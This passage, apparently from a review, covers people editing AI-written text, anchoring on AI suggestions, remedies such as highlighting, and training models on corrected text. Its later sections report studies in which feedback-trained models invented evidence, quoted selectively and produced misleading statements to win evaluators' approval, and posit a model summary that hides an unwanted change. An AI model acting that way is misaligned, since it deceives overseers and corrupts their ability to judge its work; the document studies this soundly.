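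Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used keystroke records from 869 of these editing sessions to see what the edits had achieved. They excluded 22 sessions in which participants seemed to have used AI, so the records show unaided human editing. A program scored the texts on 25 measures, grouped under five headings:

- agency: whether it is clear who does what
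- economy: whether the text conveys information efficiently, without padding or overly dense phrases
- structure: whether the main parts of a sentence are close together and well balanced
- coherence: whether each sentence follows from the last
- framing: whether context and claims appear where readers expect them

Before editing, the AI-written abstracts scored higher than the human-written ones on agency and structure and lower on coherence. After people edited them, the AI-written abstracts scored higher on economy and lower on agency than before, and no other score changed significantly. The human-written abstracts' scores did not change significantly. The differences between the two kinds of abstract therefore remained, despite an average of about 300 small edits per session.

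Participants with at least a master's degree also edited differently when they knew a model had written the text. The share of their edits that reorganised whole sentences fell by 16 percentage points, while the share that swapped one piece of text for another rose by 19 points. They mostly changed the wording and left the structure alone, although people who distrust AI writing might be expected to rework it more thoroughly. This may partly explain why human editing did so little for coherence, which depends on how sentences fit together.

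### Where newer models have caught up

Da Silva and colleagues had two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, edit the same abstracts. The models significantly improved economy and framing when given the same general instructions as the human participants. When the instructions also explained the measures, the models improved economy, agency and structure, but still not coherence.

The first result is the fairer comparison with people, because the detailed instructions described the measures that the program used for scoring. In that comparison, the models did at least as well as the human editors at improving individual sentences, and neither did much for the flow of the whole abstract. However, no one read the models' versions. A program might give a high score to an abstract that misstates the paper's results, and reviewers might reject it.

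The models helped weak abstracts most. When the researchers split the abstracts at the median on each measure, the lower half rose from the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. The upper half mostly stayed where it was, but fell by 14 percentile points on coherence. People's edits similarly improved the lowest-scoring passages and lowered the scores of the best ones. We should expect some of this from any rewriting, since replacing unusually good or bad text with ordinary text moves its score towards the average. An editor with a good abstract therefore has little to gain from asking for a general improvement and may lose some of what made it good.

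In the Microsoft Word tests, the best AI agent was better than people at making edits that someone else had specified. For creative prose, the LAMP ranking covers models from 2024, so it is poor evidence about current ones. Current models may be much closer to professional writers, but the results for abstracts can't show whether they are, because the scoring program measures sentence structure, and a detail like the 22% tip wouldn't raise the score.

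Current models tend to change more than an editor wants. Da Silva and colleagues took 200 passages that people had edited, ranging from a phrase to a whole abstract, and asked the models to improve only those passages. The models often made broader changes than the person had. Telling them to change only a word, a phrase or a sentence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This instruction also made the improvement on the weakest abstracts 4.6 percentile points smaller on average. An editor who asks for one better phrase may therefore get a new sentence and have to compare all of it with the old one before accepting the change.

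## Accepting or rejecting a suggested correction: over-reliance and its remedies

An editor can accept a rewritten sentence, reject it or change it again. The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a correct suggestion. Most remedies for over-reliance take time, and some may also cause under-reliance.

### Anchoring on the first version

People who see an answer before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, observed this in four policy experts who analysed interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first listed the topics that came up. Two worked without help and produced a joint list of 27 topics. The other two started from 22 topics suggested by GPT-4 and ended with 12, because they mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their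 own. The experts read different interviews, which may explain part of the difference. But the final list of 20 topics that all four agreed on included five that GPT-4 had missed completely, such as policing and surveillance.

The experts then labelled other interviews, paragraph by paragraph, with the 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already in place. Their average agreement with GPT-4, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is complete agreement, was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its labels. They also worked faster with the labels, averaging 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. The speed averages cover only three of the experts, whose gains varied widely. One went from 110 to 130 words a minute and another from 87 to 330.

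Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a larger shift among 410 crowdworkers who labelled excerpts from community discussions, including conversations among New Yorkers about Covid vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when the crowdworkers weren't shown them, and between 81% and 87% when they saw them as suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

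Unlike the experts, the crowdworkers did not save time by using suggestions. They took 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the difference. People who saw suggestions were more confident and felt they understood the task better, but they failed simple test questions about as often as those who saw none.

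The shift was large enough to change the conclusions a researcher might draw. In the unassisted labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal reason for getting vaccinated, with four excerpts. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, it had 19 excerpts and tied for second most common. GPT-4 also appeared much more accurate when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unassisted ones. An organisation will therefore overrate a model if it tests the model against the model's own suggestions after people have approved them.

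These tasks had no known right answers. Some people may have recognised that GPT-4's suggestion included a theme they would have missed, and in those cases accepting it was an improvement. The two studies show how strongly suggestions influence people, but measuring over-reliance requires cases where the suggestion is known to be wrong.

### Effort, fluency and a good record

Besides anchoring, people also accept wrong suggestions because checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But people also skip easy checks. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, mention a lawyer whom a judge sanctioned for relying on a court case that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer could have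 caught the error by looking up the case.

Fluent wording may also make a false statement seem more accurate, but there is little direct evidence of this in clinical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that tested whether the fluent, assured language of generative models makes clinicians more likely to follow bad advice.

A run of good suggestions can make people less watchful. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade. The last column is a calculation that applies these rates to the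 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the second set:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Accepting all 40 of the product's suggestions would have given 70% accuracy, so the less experienced radiologists did worse than they would have by doing so. They rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, which is under-reliance, but accepted most of the wrong ones. When a suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

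The experiment is not direct evidence about editing, because the radiologists were grading images. Most organisations also wouldn't tolerate a real product whose suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because it had no second group who saw errors from the start.

### Measuring over-reliance

An overall accuracy figure can hide over-reliance, so researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong suggestions, as the fact-checking studies did. They also need to know how people do on the same cases without help, because the cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too:

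> harm from wrong suggestions = accuracy without help − accuracy with help, both on cases the model got wrong

Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment shows why people with AI help should be compared with people without it. People who read ChatGPT's explanations were right on 87% of the claims when the explanation was right and 35% when it was wrong. Without help, people were right on 61% of the claims that ChatGPT got right and 49% of those it got wrong. Its right explanations therefore raised accuracy by 26 points, and its wrong ones lowered it by 14, much less than the 52-point difference between 87% and 35%. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so the average gain was 0.78 × 26 − 0.22 × 14, or about 17 points. If it had been right on only a third of them, the gains and losses would nearly have cancelled out.

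Clinicians show the same pattern. In a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises, correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below what people achieved without it. (The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.)

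### Doctors and drafted replies

Many American health systems now give doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages. Doctors therefore routinely decide whether to accept AI text, and the most obvious problem is that they usually don't use it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed computer logs from 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. The system also gave staff more to read, because it wrote drafts for every incoming message even though 80% of the messages never got a reply.

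*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients from 2023 to 2025. Raters often judged the drafts to be as good as clinicians' own replies, or better, and several studies noted their empathy. But in pilots with real patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload.

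*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a doctor cutting a 103-word draft to a 59-word reply. The patient had written about knee and elbow pain, and the draft included a suggestion that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, an explanation of where test results would appear and an invitation to book another appointment. In another example, the doctor kept the first paragraph of the draft unchanged and rewrote the second with details about the patient.

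Doctors may take longer to edit an AI-drafted reply to a patient than to write their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Sarah Preum, one of the lead researchers, says that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". The researchers estimated the editing needed by comparing AI drafts with real replies, and did not time doctors at work.

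Low use is not necessarily under-reliance. A doctor who ignores a generic draft may be making a sensible choice, and these studies don't separate good drafts from bad ones. Doctors who use few drafts can also over-rely on the ones they do use. A doctor who discards four drafts because they are too long may still send the fifth with a wrong dose in it. Frequent editing doesn't rule out over-reliance either, because someone can shorten a message and make its tone warmer without noticing that it misstates a test result.

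Some field evidence suggests that doctors keep to their own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, checked whether doctors were copying from a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is reasonable evidence that the chatbot did not change the notes much overall. But a few wrongly accepted suggestions among many notes would be hard to detect this way, and the doctors wrote their own notes instead of correcting a draft.

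### Making people think before they accept

One group of remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupts people so that they think about a case before accepting an answer. Ashktorab and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation over-relied on it less, though they disliked the procedure. Ashktorab and colleagues tested whether this also works when the AI writes text.

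They recruited 34 IBM employees, who each answered eight questions about company policy, such as vacation rules or maternity leave, for a total of 272 tasks. For each question, participants had a policy document averaging 555 words and a suggested answer from an early language model, Flan-T5-XXL. Four of the eight suggestions were plausible but wrong. Each person had one of three forms of help, which appeared in half of their tasks:

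- writing their own answer before seeing the model's
- reading the document before seeing the rest of the task
- highlighting in the document that showed which sentences most resembled the suggestion

None of the three forms of help significantly reduced the use of wrong suggestions or the damage they did. Answers may have been slightly better overall with help, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

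This was not a strong test, because only about 11 people received each form of help and there was little over-reliance to reduce. Participants used 92% of the good suggestions and only 13% of the wrong ones (about 18 of 136). They were instructed to check answers against a short document on the same screen, which is much easier than having to search for evidence.

Writing an answer first did not always keep people from accepting a bad suggestion. One participant, asked about health benefits for someone who had retired and then taken a job with another company, first wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the model's suggestion, they changed their answer to say that the person had to sign up with the new employer or might lose benefits, though the document did not support this. People whose first attempt is wrong or empty may welcome an answer that looks complete.

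Editing also allows a kind of over-reliance that cannot occur with yes-or-no decisions. The model's answer to a question about booking a hotel for a private trip included the false statement that employees could use the company credit card. One participant kept that statement and added the correct rule, that employees should pay with a personal card. The resulting answer contradicted itself, but a grader who checked only for the correct rule would miss the error.

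Having to write first may have a side effect. On tasks where no form of help appeared, people in the write-first group used the model's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people tired of writing their own answers and leaned on the model when they were allowed to. One participant complained that it is always easier to edit someone else's work than to start from scratch, which is a drawback of writing first if the draft is meant to save time.

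The study also tried to count over-reliers and under-reliers. Twelve people used at least one wrong suggestion, and their answers scored lower over the eight tasks than other people's (about 34 to 36 points, compared with 43). The scoring partly explains this gap, since an answer that contains a false suggestion loses points for accuracy. The paper defines under-reliers as people who never used a good suggestion and counts 19 of them. That count cannot be correct by that definition, because the other figures imply that only about 11 of the 136 good suggestions went unused. When people ignored a good suggestion, they often copied long passages from the document instead, which made the answer accurate but long-winded.

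Ashktorab and colleagues recommend forcing people to think only when the AI's confidence is low. That would limit the extra work, but it would do nothing about models' high-confidence errors, which were common in the routing studies.

Another option is to hide the suggestion while people work, as in Berger and colleagues' method. For *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) at the language-learning company Duolingo had annotators label short sentences by what they revealed about the speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considered a model's labels. They used disagreements between earlier human labels and the model's to choose which sentences to relabel, and a senior expert reviewed some of the remaining disagreements. If a case was still unclear, the annotator's label stood. They adopted this procedure because of the two annotation studies described above, but did not test whether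 it reduced anchoring. Hiding the suggestion suits labelling better than rewriting, because an editor who writes a full version before seeing the model's has already done most of the work.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting asks less of people than writing an answer first. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consultancy Accenture, which involved 140 research professionals according to Fortune (2024). Each participant had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles. They received a ChatGPT draft for each and could use as much or as little of it as they liked. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three versions:

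- no highlighting
- orange for statements that might be false, with a list in blue of requested information that the draft had left out
- the same, with purple for text that matched the request and reliable sources

People without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first task and 10% more in the second than those with it. So for every 100 errors that people with highlighting missed, the others missed 131 and 110. The effect on omissions was much larger:

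| Highlighting | Omissions found | Extra time, first and second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and correct text | 48% | 43% and 61% |

When correct text was marked as well, people took much longer and found no more omissions. Readers may feel obliged to check any text that is marked. Tools should therefore mark only text that needs attention.

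The highlighting helped people more here than it would in most real products, because the researchers had no finished tool and chose what to mark using a mixture of programs and human judgement. Surprisingly, people still overlooked about half of the omissions, even though the missing information was listed outright. The researchers also planted some errors without marking them, but the article gives no separate figures for these, so we can't tell whether people became more careful in general or only checked what was highlighted. If they only checked the highlights, a tool that misses an error could make people less likely to find it, as happened when developers concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on.

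In the IBM study, highlighting had no significant effect. It marked the parts of the document that resembled the suggestion, not the doubtful parts of the suggestion, and one participant said it nearly always missed the passage with the answer. The evidence from translation lies between these two results. Marks helped translators correct serious errors but did not consistently save them time.

The Accenture summaries also showed signs of anchoring. The final texts were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's drafts, even though participants knew they could write their own. The similarity alone doesn't show that people kept too much, because a good draft needs few changes. But participants also found only a low share of the omissions, and together these results suggest that they mainly worked on what was on the page and seldom looked for what was missing.

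Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they were now more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, who led the MIT side of the research, interprets this as overconfidence. People may also have used the highlighting without learning from it, in which case the benefit would disappear once the highlighting was removed. Highlighting did not reduce people's trust in the tools or their willingness to use them, so an organisation can probably introduce it without driving people away.

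### General warnings

A warning is the cheapest remedy because it needs no error detector and takes seconds to read. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, half of the participants saw a line below each answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Their average accuracy ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

| Answer | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
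| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning did not make people doubt true answers, so it did not cause under-reliance. But it worked best on blatant fabrications, which people already tended to disbelieve. People who saw the warning clicked "dislike" on more of the false answers. The warning had no significant effect on how many answers they liked or shared.

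A warning also failed to stop many of the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study from following the AI's wrong verdicts. The same general warning below every answer gives readers no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

### Reading only the model's account

A model that has edited a long document often adds a summary of its changes. Reviewers may be tempted to read only the summary, especially after several have proved accurate. Suppose a model corrects the name of the Forth Bridge's designer, improves the clumsy sentence and changes the opening date from 1890 to 1880. If its summary lists only the first two changes, a reviewer who relies on it won't know there is a third to reject. The Accenture result suggests that few people would notice the missing change, since those without highlighting found only 17% of the omissions even when they had the full draft and the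 original request.

A simple remedy for changes to text is to have a program compare the two versions word by word and show every difference, including any the model did not list. This works well when the edits are small. When the model has rewritten whole paragraphs, as models often do without being asked, the comparison marks nearly everything and the reviewer has to read both versions in full. Asking for small edits therefore makes it safer and faster to decide whether to accept them.

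Comparing versions does not show what the model did to produce them. A reviewer who reads in the summary that the model checked each claim against a source needs to see the searches and quotations to confirm it. Similarly, for code, a record of the tests that ran, including any that failed, is better evidence than a statement that all of them passed.

### Loss of skill

All these remedies depend on a reviewer who can recognise a mistake, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. People who learn a job by approving a model's work may never gain that experience.

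There is little direct evidence that this happens. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, discusses the risk that trainees will lose the habit of forming their own diagnoses, but the warnings it cites about accepting fluent answers too early come from opinion pieces and surveys. It also reports that structured help from a model can improve trainees' immediate diagnostic performance, but that doesn't show what they could do without the model. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people unaided before and after months of working with a model, and compare them with others who had worked without one.

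## Training models on corrected text

Correcting a sentence improves one draft, but a developer who collects thousands of corrections can train a model on them so that its later drafts need less correcting. Any faults the editors missed also go into the training data.

### Three uses of a correction

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from the same edit. Suppose a model writes that the Forth Bridge was "the one having the longest" span in the world, and an editor changes this to "it had the longest span in the world". A developer can use the edit as:

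- **An example to imitate.** Training makes the model more likely to write the corrected sentence when it gets the same request. The draft plays no part.
- **A preference.** Training makes the corrected sentence more likely relative to the draft.
- **A cost.** The developer counts how many words the editor changed and trains a second model to predict that number for other drafts. The predictions then serve as a reward model, which favours drafts that should need little editing.

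A common way to train on preferences, direct preference optimization, increases this quantity:

> log (probability of the correction now ÷ before training) − log (probability of the draft now ÷ before training)

If the correction becomes twice as likely and the draft half as likely, the result is log 2 − log ½ = log 4.

Each use has a weakness. If a hurried editor only half repairs a sentence, a model trained to imitate the edit learns to write the half-repaired version, while a model trained on preferences learns only that this version is better than the draft. Learning from the amount of editing depends on predicting that amount well for drafts unlike those the editor saw. Misra and colleagues therefore train a separate model by each method. As people use the models, a program tracks how much they edit each one's drafts and increasingly chooses the model whose drafts need the least editing.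 In two writing tasks, this did better than any single method across a range of settings. The editors were simulated, though, so the result doesn't show how well this works with people who overlook things.

A developer can also train an editing model, which receives a draft and produces a corrected version.

### Rewards built on writers' edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on the LAMP edits they had collected earlier. They used 1,282 pairs, each made up of a model-written paragraph and a professional writer's edit of it. From each pair they took a preference for the edited version and a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. Their best reward model was a version of ModernBERT, a fairly small language model that classifies text but doesn't write it.

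They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five collections, each with a known preferred text. The table shows how often three models picked that text:

| Collection | Reward model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (human against AI writing) | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| LAMP (paragraphs kept out of training) | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Art or Artifice (long texts) | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
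| Style Mimic (two human texts) | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena (two AI texts, judged by the public) | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

The reward model's lead over o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, comes entirely from the first two collections; o3 did as well or better on the other three. A commercial AI detector also scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so the reward model may have succeeded there by recognising machine-written prose. The LAMP paragraphs are the same kind of text the reward model had trained on. Writers' edits can evidently teach a model to spot the faults those writers correct, but the results are weaker evidence that it learned to judge writing in general.

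Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit text, using the passages the writers had marked, their rewrites and the finished paragraphs. For each of 100 new drafts, an editing model produced 20 versions, and a program discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the highest-scoring version and a randomly chosen version. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the highest-scoring of many edits.

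When the reward model scored one version above another, the writers agreed 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The ranking included no version edited by a person, so it can't show whether the trained system matched the writers it had learned from. The researchers say its output is far from expert quality.

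### Teaching a model to edit

A model trained to imitate human edits can learn to copy drafts instead of editing them. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group write feedback on models' answers and another edit the answers to fit it, which produced 14,461 edited answers. A model trained on these edits often made no changes. The researchers suspect this is because people keep most of a draft's words, so a model can predict most of the edited text correctly by copying the draft.

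They then also trained it on preference pairs, each with a good edit as the preferred text. The alternative was an unchanged copy in half the pairs and an edit that ignored the feedback in the other half. The full system included a second model that wrote feedback, and it had many drafts and edits to choose from. It scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 92.3 in March 2025. The score reflects the whole system, including the extra computation, so it doesn't show how much the human edits contributed.

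Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for editing the way people do. The model edited hostile, unclear or unserious arguments that people had posted online, rather than drafts written by a model. But they aimed for small, separate edits that a person can accept or reject one at a time, which would suit drafts of any kind.

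Each edit had to pass three automatic checks, based largely on a collection of 172,692 human edits. The new sentence had to stay close to the original meaning, it had to be no less fluent, and the pattern of kept, deleted and added words had to resemble a human edit. The program applied only the edits that passed and then estimated how appropriate the whole argument had become:

> reward = weight × appropriateness + (1 − weight) × share of edits that passed

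If three of four edits pass, the argument scores 0.6 for appropriateness, and the weight is 0.5, then the reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675.

| Model | Edits that passed all checks | Arguments that became appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 54% | 40% |
| Trained for appropriateness only | 32% | 90% |
| Trained with the full reward | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-5, not specially trained | 62% | 62% |

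A model rewarded only for the result achieved it by rewriting freely, and the full reward prevented most of this rewriting. However, the models were scored with the same checks used in training, which favours the trained model. When three people rated how human-like the edits were on a five-point scale, the trained model averaged 4.46 and the untrained one 4.42.

The three evaluators also compared four revisions of each of 100 arguments for overall quality. The trained model's version after 11 rounds of editing ranked first 82% of the time, its version after one round 9%, the untrained model's 8% and an older rewriting system's 1%. Over those 11 rounds, however, the argument's similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to about 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the share of edits that passed all the checks fell by 29 percentage points. Ziegenbein and colleagues conclude that repeated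 editing pushes a text towards generic politeness and away from what its author meant. Training a model on the evaluators' preferences would therefore reward edits that have this effect.

### How overlooked faults enter training

Suppose a reviewer improves the clumsy sentence about the Forth Bridge but overlooks "Thomas Bouch designed it". If the model is trained to imitate the corrected draft, it learns to repeat the false name. If it is trained to prefer the corrected draft to the original, both name Bouch, so training doesn't discourage the error. If training penalizes the model for the amount of editing, the false sentence adds no penalty. Had the model written that it didn't know who designed the bridge, the reviewer would have looked up the names and added them, and the honest sentence would have counted as the worse one.

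Training can also change the mix of faults that remain. Suppose a set of drafts has 50 clumsy sentences and 50 false names, and reviewers notice 80% of the clumsy sentences but only 10% of the false names. If training removes faults in proportion to how often reviewers notice them, 10 clumsy sentences and 45 false names remain. The total falls from 100 to 55, but the share of faults that are false names rises from 50% to 82%. Training can also increase the number of faults that reviewers miss. If wrong answers pass review more often when they include an invented quotation, training makes invented quotations more common.

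There is some direct evidence that faults accepted by checkers make training less effective. *ContextRL* (2026) studied answers that reach the right result through faulty reasoning, which a checker who looks only at the result would accept. The researchers built training sets of 50,000 answers, with 0% to 30% of them flawed in this way, and the set with no such answers produced the largest gains. Model checkers caught more of these answers when they had more reference material.

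A widely cited 2024 study by Wen and colleagues provides evidence that training can make errors more convincing. Besides the programming experiment, they trained models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers. Judges had three minutes per answer. With a reward model based on general human preferences, training raised the judges' approval by 9.4 points without making the answers more accurate. Judges approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The trained models invented evidence or quoted selectively, and in the programming task they wrote code that was harder to read.

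A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakens this evidence considerably. It found that the training program had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at any length. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could favour arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

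When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna's team repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human judges. The problem was milder in the programming experiment, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. Wen's team told Chandna's team that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges can't check everything either.

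The 2024 results show what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right from wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in well-run training. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and they note that it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on user feedback. That is a reason for caution with the method of Misra and colleagues. They expect users' edits to be fairly good because users need the text themselves, but someone who needs an email quickly may send it without checking the facts.

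*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its answers the top rating, an increase of 48%. On a test set about marketplace advice, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Higher ratings therefore don't guarantee more honest text, although this comparison doesn't show whether the evaluators could have noticed the problems.

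### Whether better checking produces better models

McAleese and colleagues assumed that if CriticGPT helps people find more bugs, models trained on those people's judgements will write better code. They did not test this because they considered it too expensive to collect judgements with and without critiques, train a model on each set and compare the code the two models wrote. They said the assumption might be wrong because a critic can introduce consistent biases. People's scattered mistakes may partly cancel out, but a critic that always flags the same harmless habit would train the model to avoid it. They also did not know how many false alarms to accept in exchange for finding more bugs.

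*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Its experiments used language models as judges to reward other models during training, and the most accurate judge did not always produce the best model. In one comparison, a model rewarded by a specially trained judge that reasoned before deciding reached a peak rating of 803 but later fell to 501. By then, the model rewarded by an ordinary judge was rated 542. When the judges gave only a verdict, the specially trained judge produced the higher-rated model throughout.

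Corrected answers can still make a large difference. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trained by reinforcement learning to do medical calculations. One was rewarded for matching a benchmark's original answers, and the other for matching answers that models had recomputed under doctors' oversight. Both started at 28% accuracy, measured against the doctors' own answers. The copy trained on the original answers reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on the corrected ones reached 51.9%. No copy was trained on answers corrected by doctors alone or by models alone, so the experiment can't show whether the combination was necessary.

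Training does not always need people's judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained two assistants, one using a reward model based on human labels and the other using a reward model based on labels that a model generated without human supervision. The two scored the same on average. The one trained with model labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were more accurate. Another model scored both assistants, and the researchers did not train a third on a combination of human and model labels.

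No one yet seems to have published a version of the test that McAleese and colleagues described. The nearest recent experiment, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), compared human, model and combined labels, but not corrected text. The researchers had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers for every pair in a collection and trained a reward model on its choices. Where the reward model's scores gave GPT-4o's choice little support, the choice was probably wrong, so they replaced some of these labels with human ones. After several rounds, the final reward model relabelled the whole collection. The method used only 6% to 7% as many human labels as labelling everything by hand.

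They then trained otherwise similar models on each set of labels. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the model before this training:

| Who labelled the pairs | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random few | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

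The model trained on the routed combination of labels beat those trained on labels from people alone or GPT-4o alone, so the complementarity in the labels carried over to the trained model. The lead over people alone was only about two points, however, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the outputs. The comparison also favours the combination, because its final labels came from a reward model trained on a cleaned set, while the human labels were used with their errors. To separate the effect of routing from that of cleaning, the researchers would have had to clean the human labels in the same way. The result is evidence for routing but not for critiques, because the human labels came from existing collections and the people who made them never saw GPT-4o's choices.

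In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on corrected versions of its own programs. People first explained what was wrong with programs the model had written. For example, one program was supposed to add the three smallest positive numbers in a list, and the reviewer pointed out that it also counted zero and negative numbers. A second copy of the model, trained to use such comments, rewrote the programs. The researchers then trained the original model on the rewrites that passed all the tests.

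Training a model on repairs that a model had made from human comments raised the share of new problems it solved at the first attempt by ten percentage points. Training on repairs written by people helped less, and comments written by a model gave much worse results than human ones. The combination did better than either people or models alone. People found the faults and the model made the repairs, which is the opposite of CriticGPT's division of labour. However, the collection contained only 195 human-annotated programs, and the model was far weaker than current ones, which may well write better comments.
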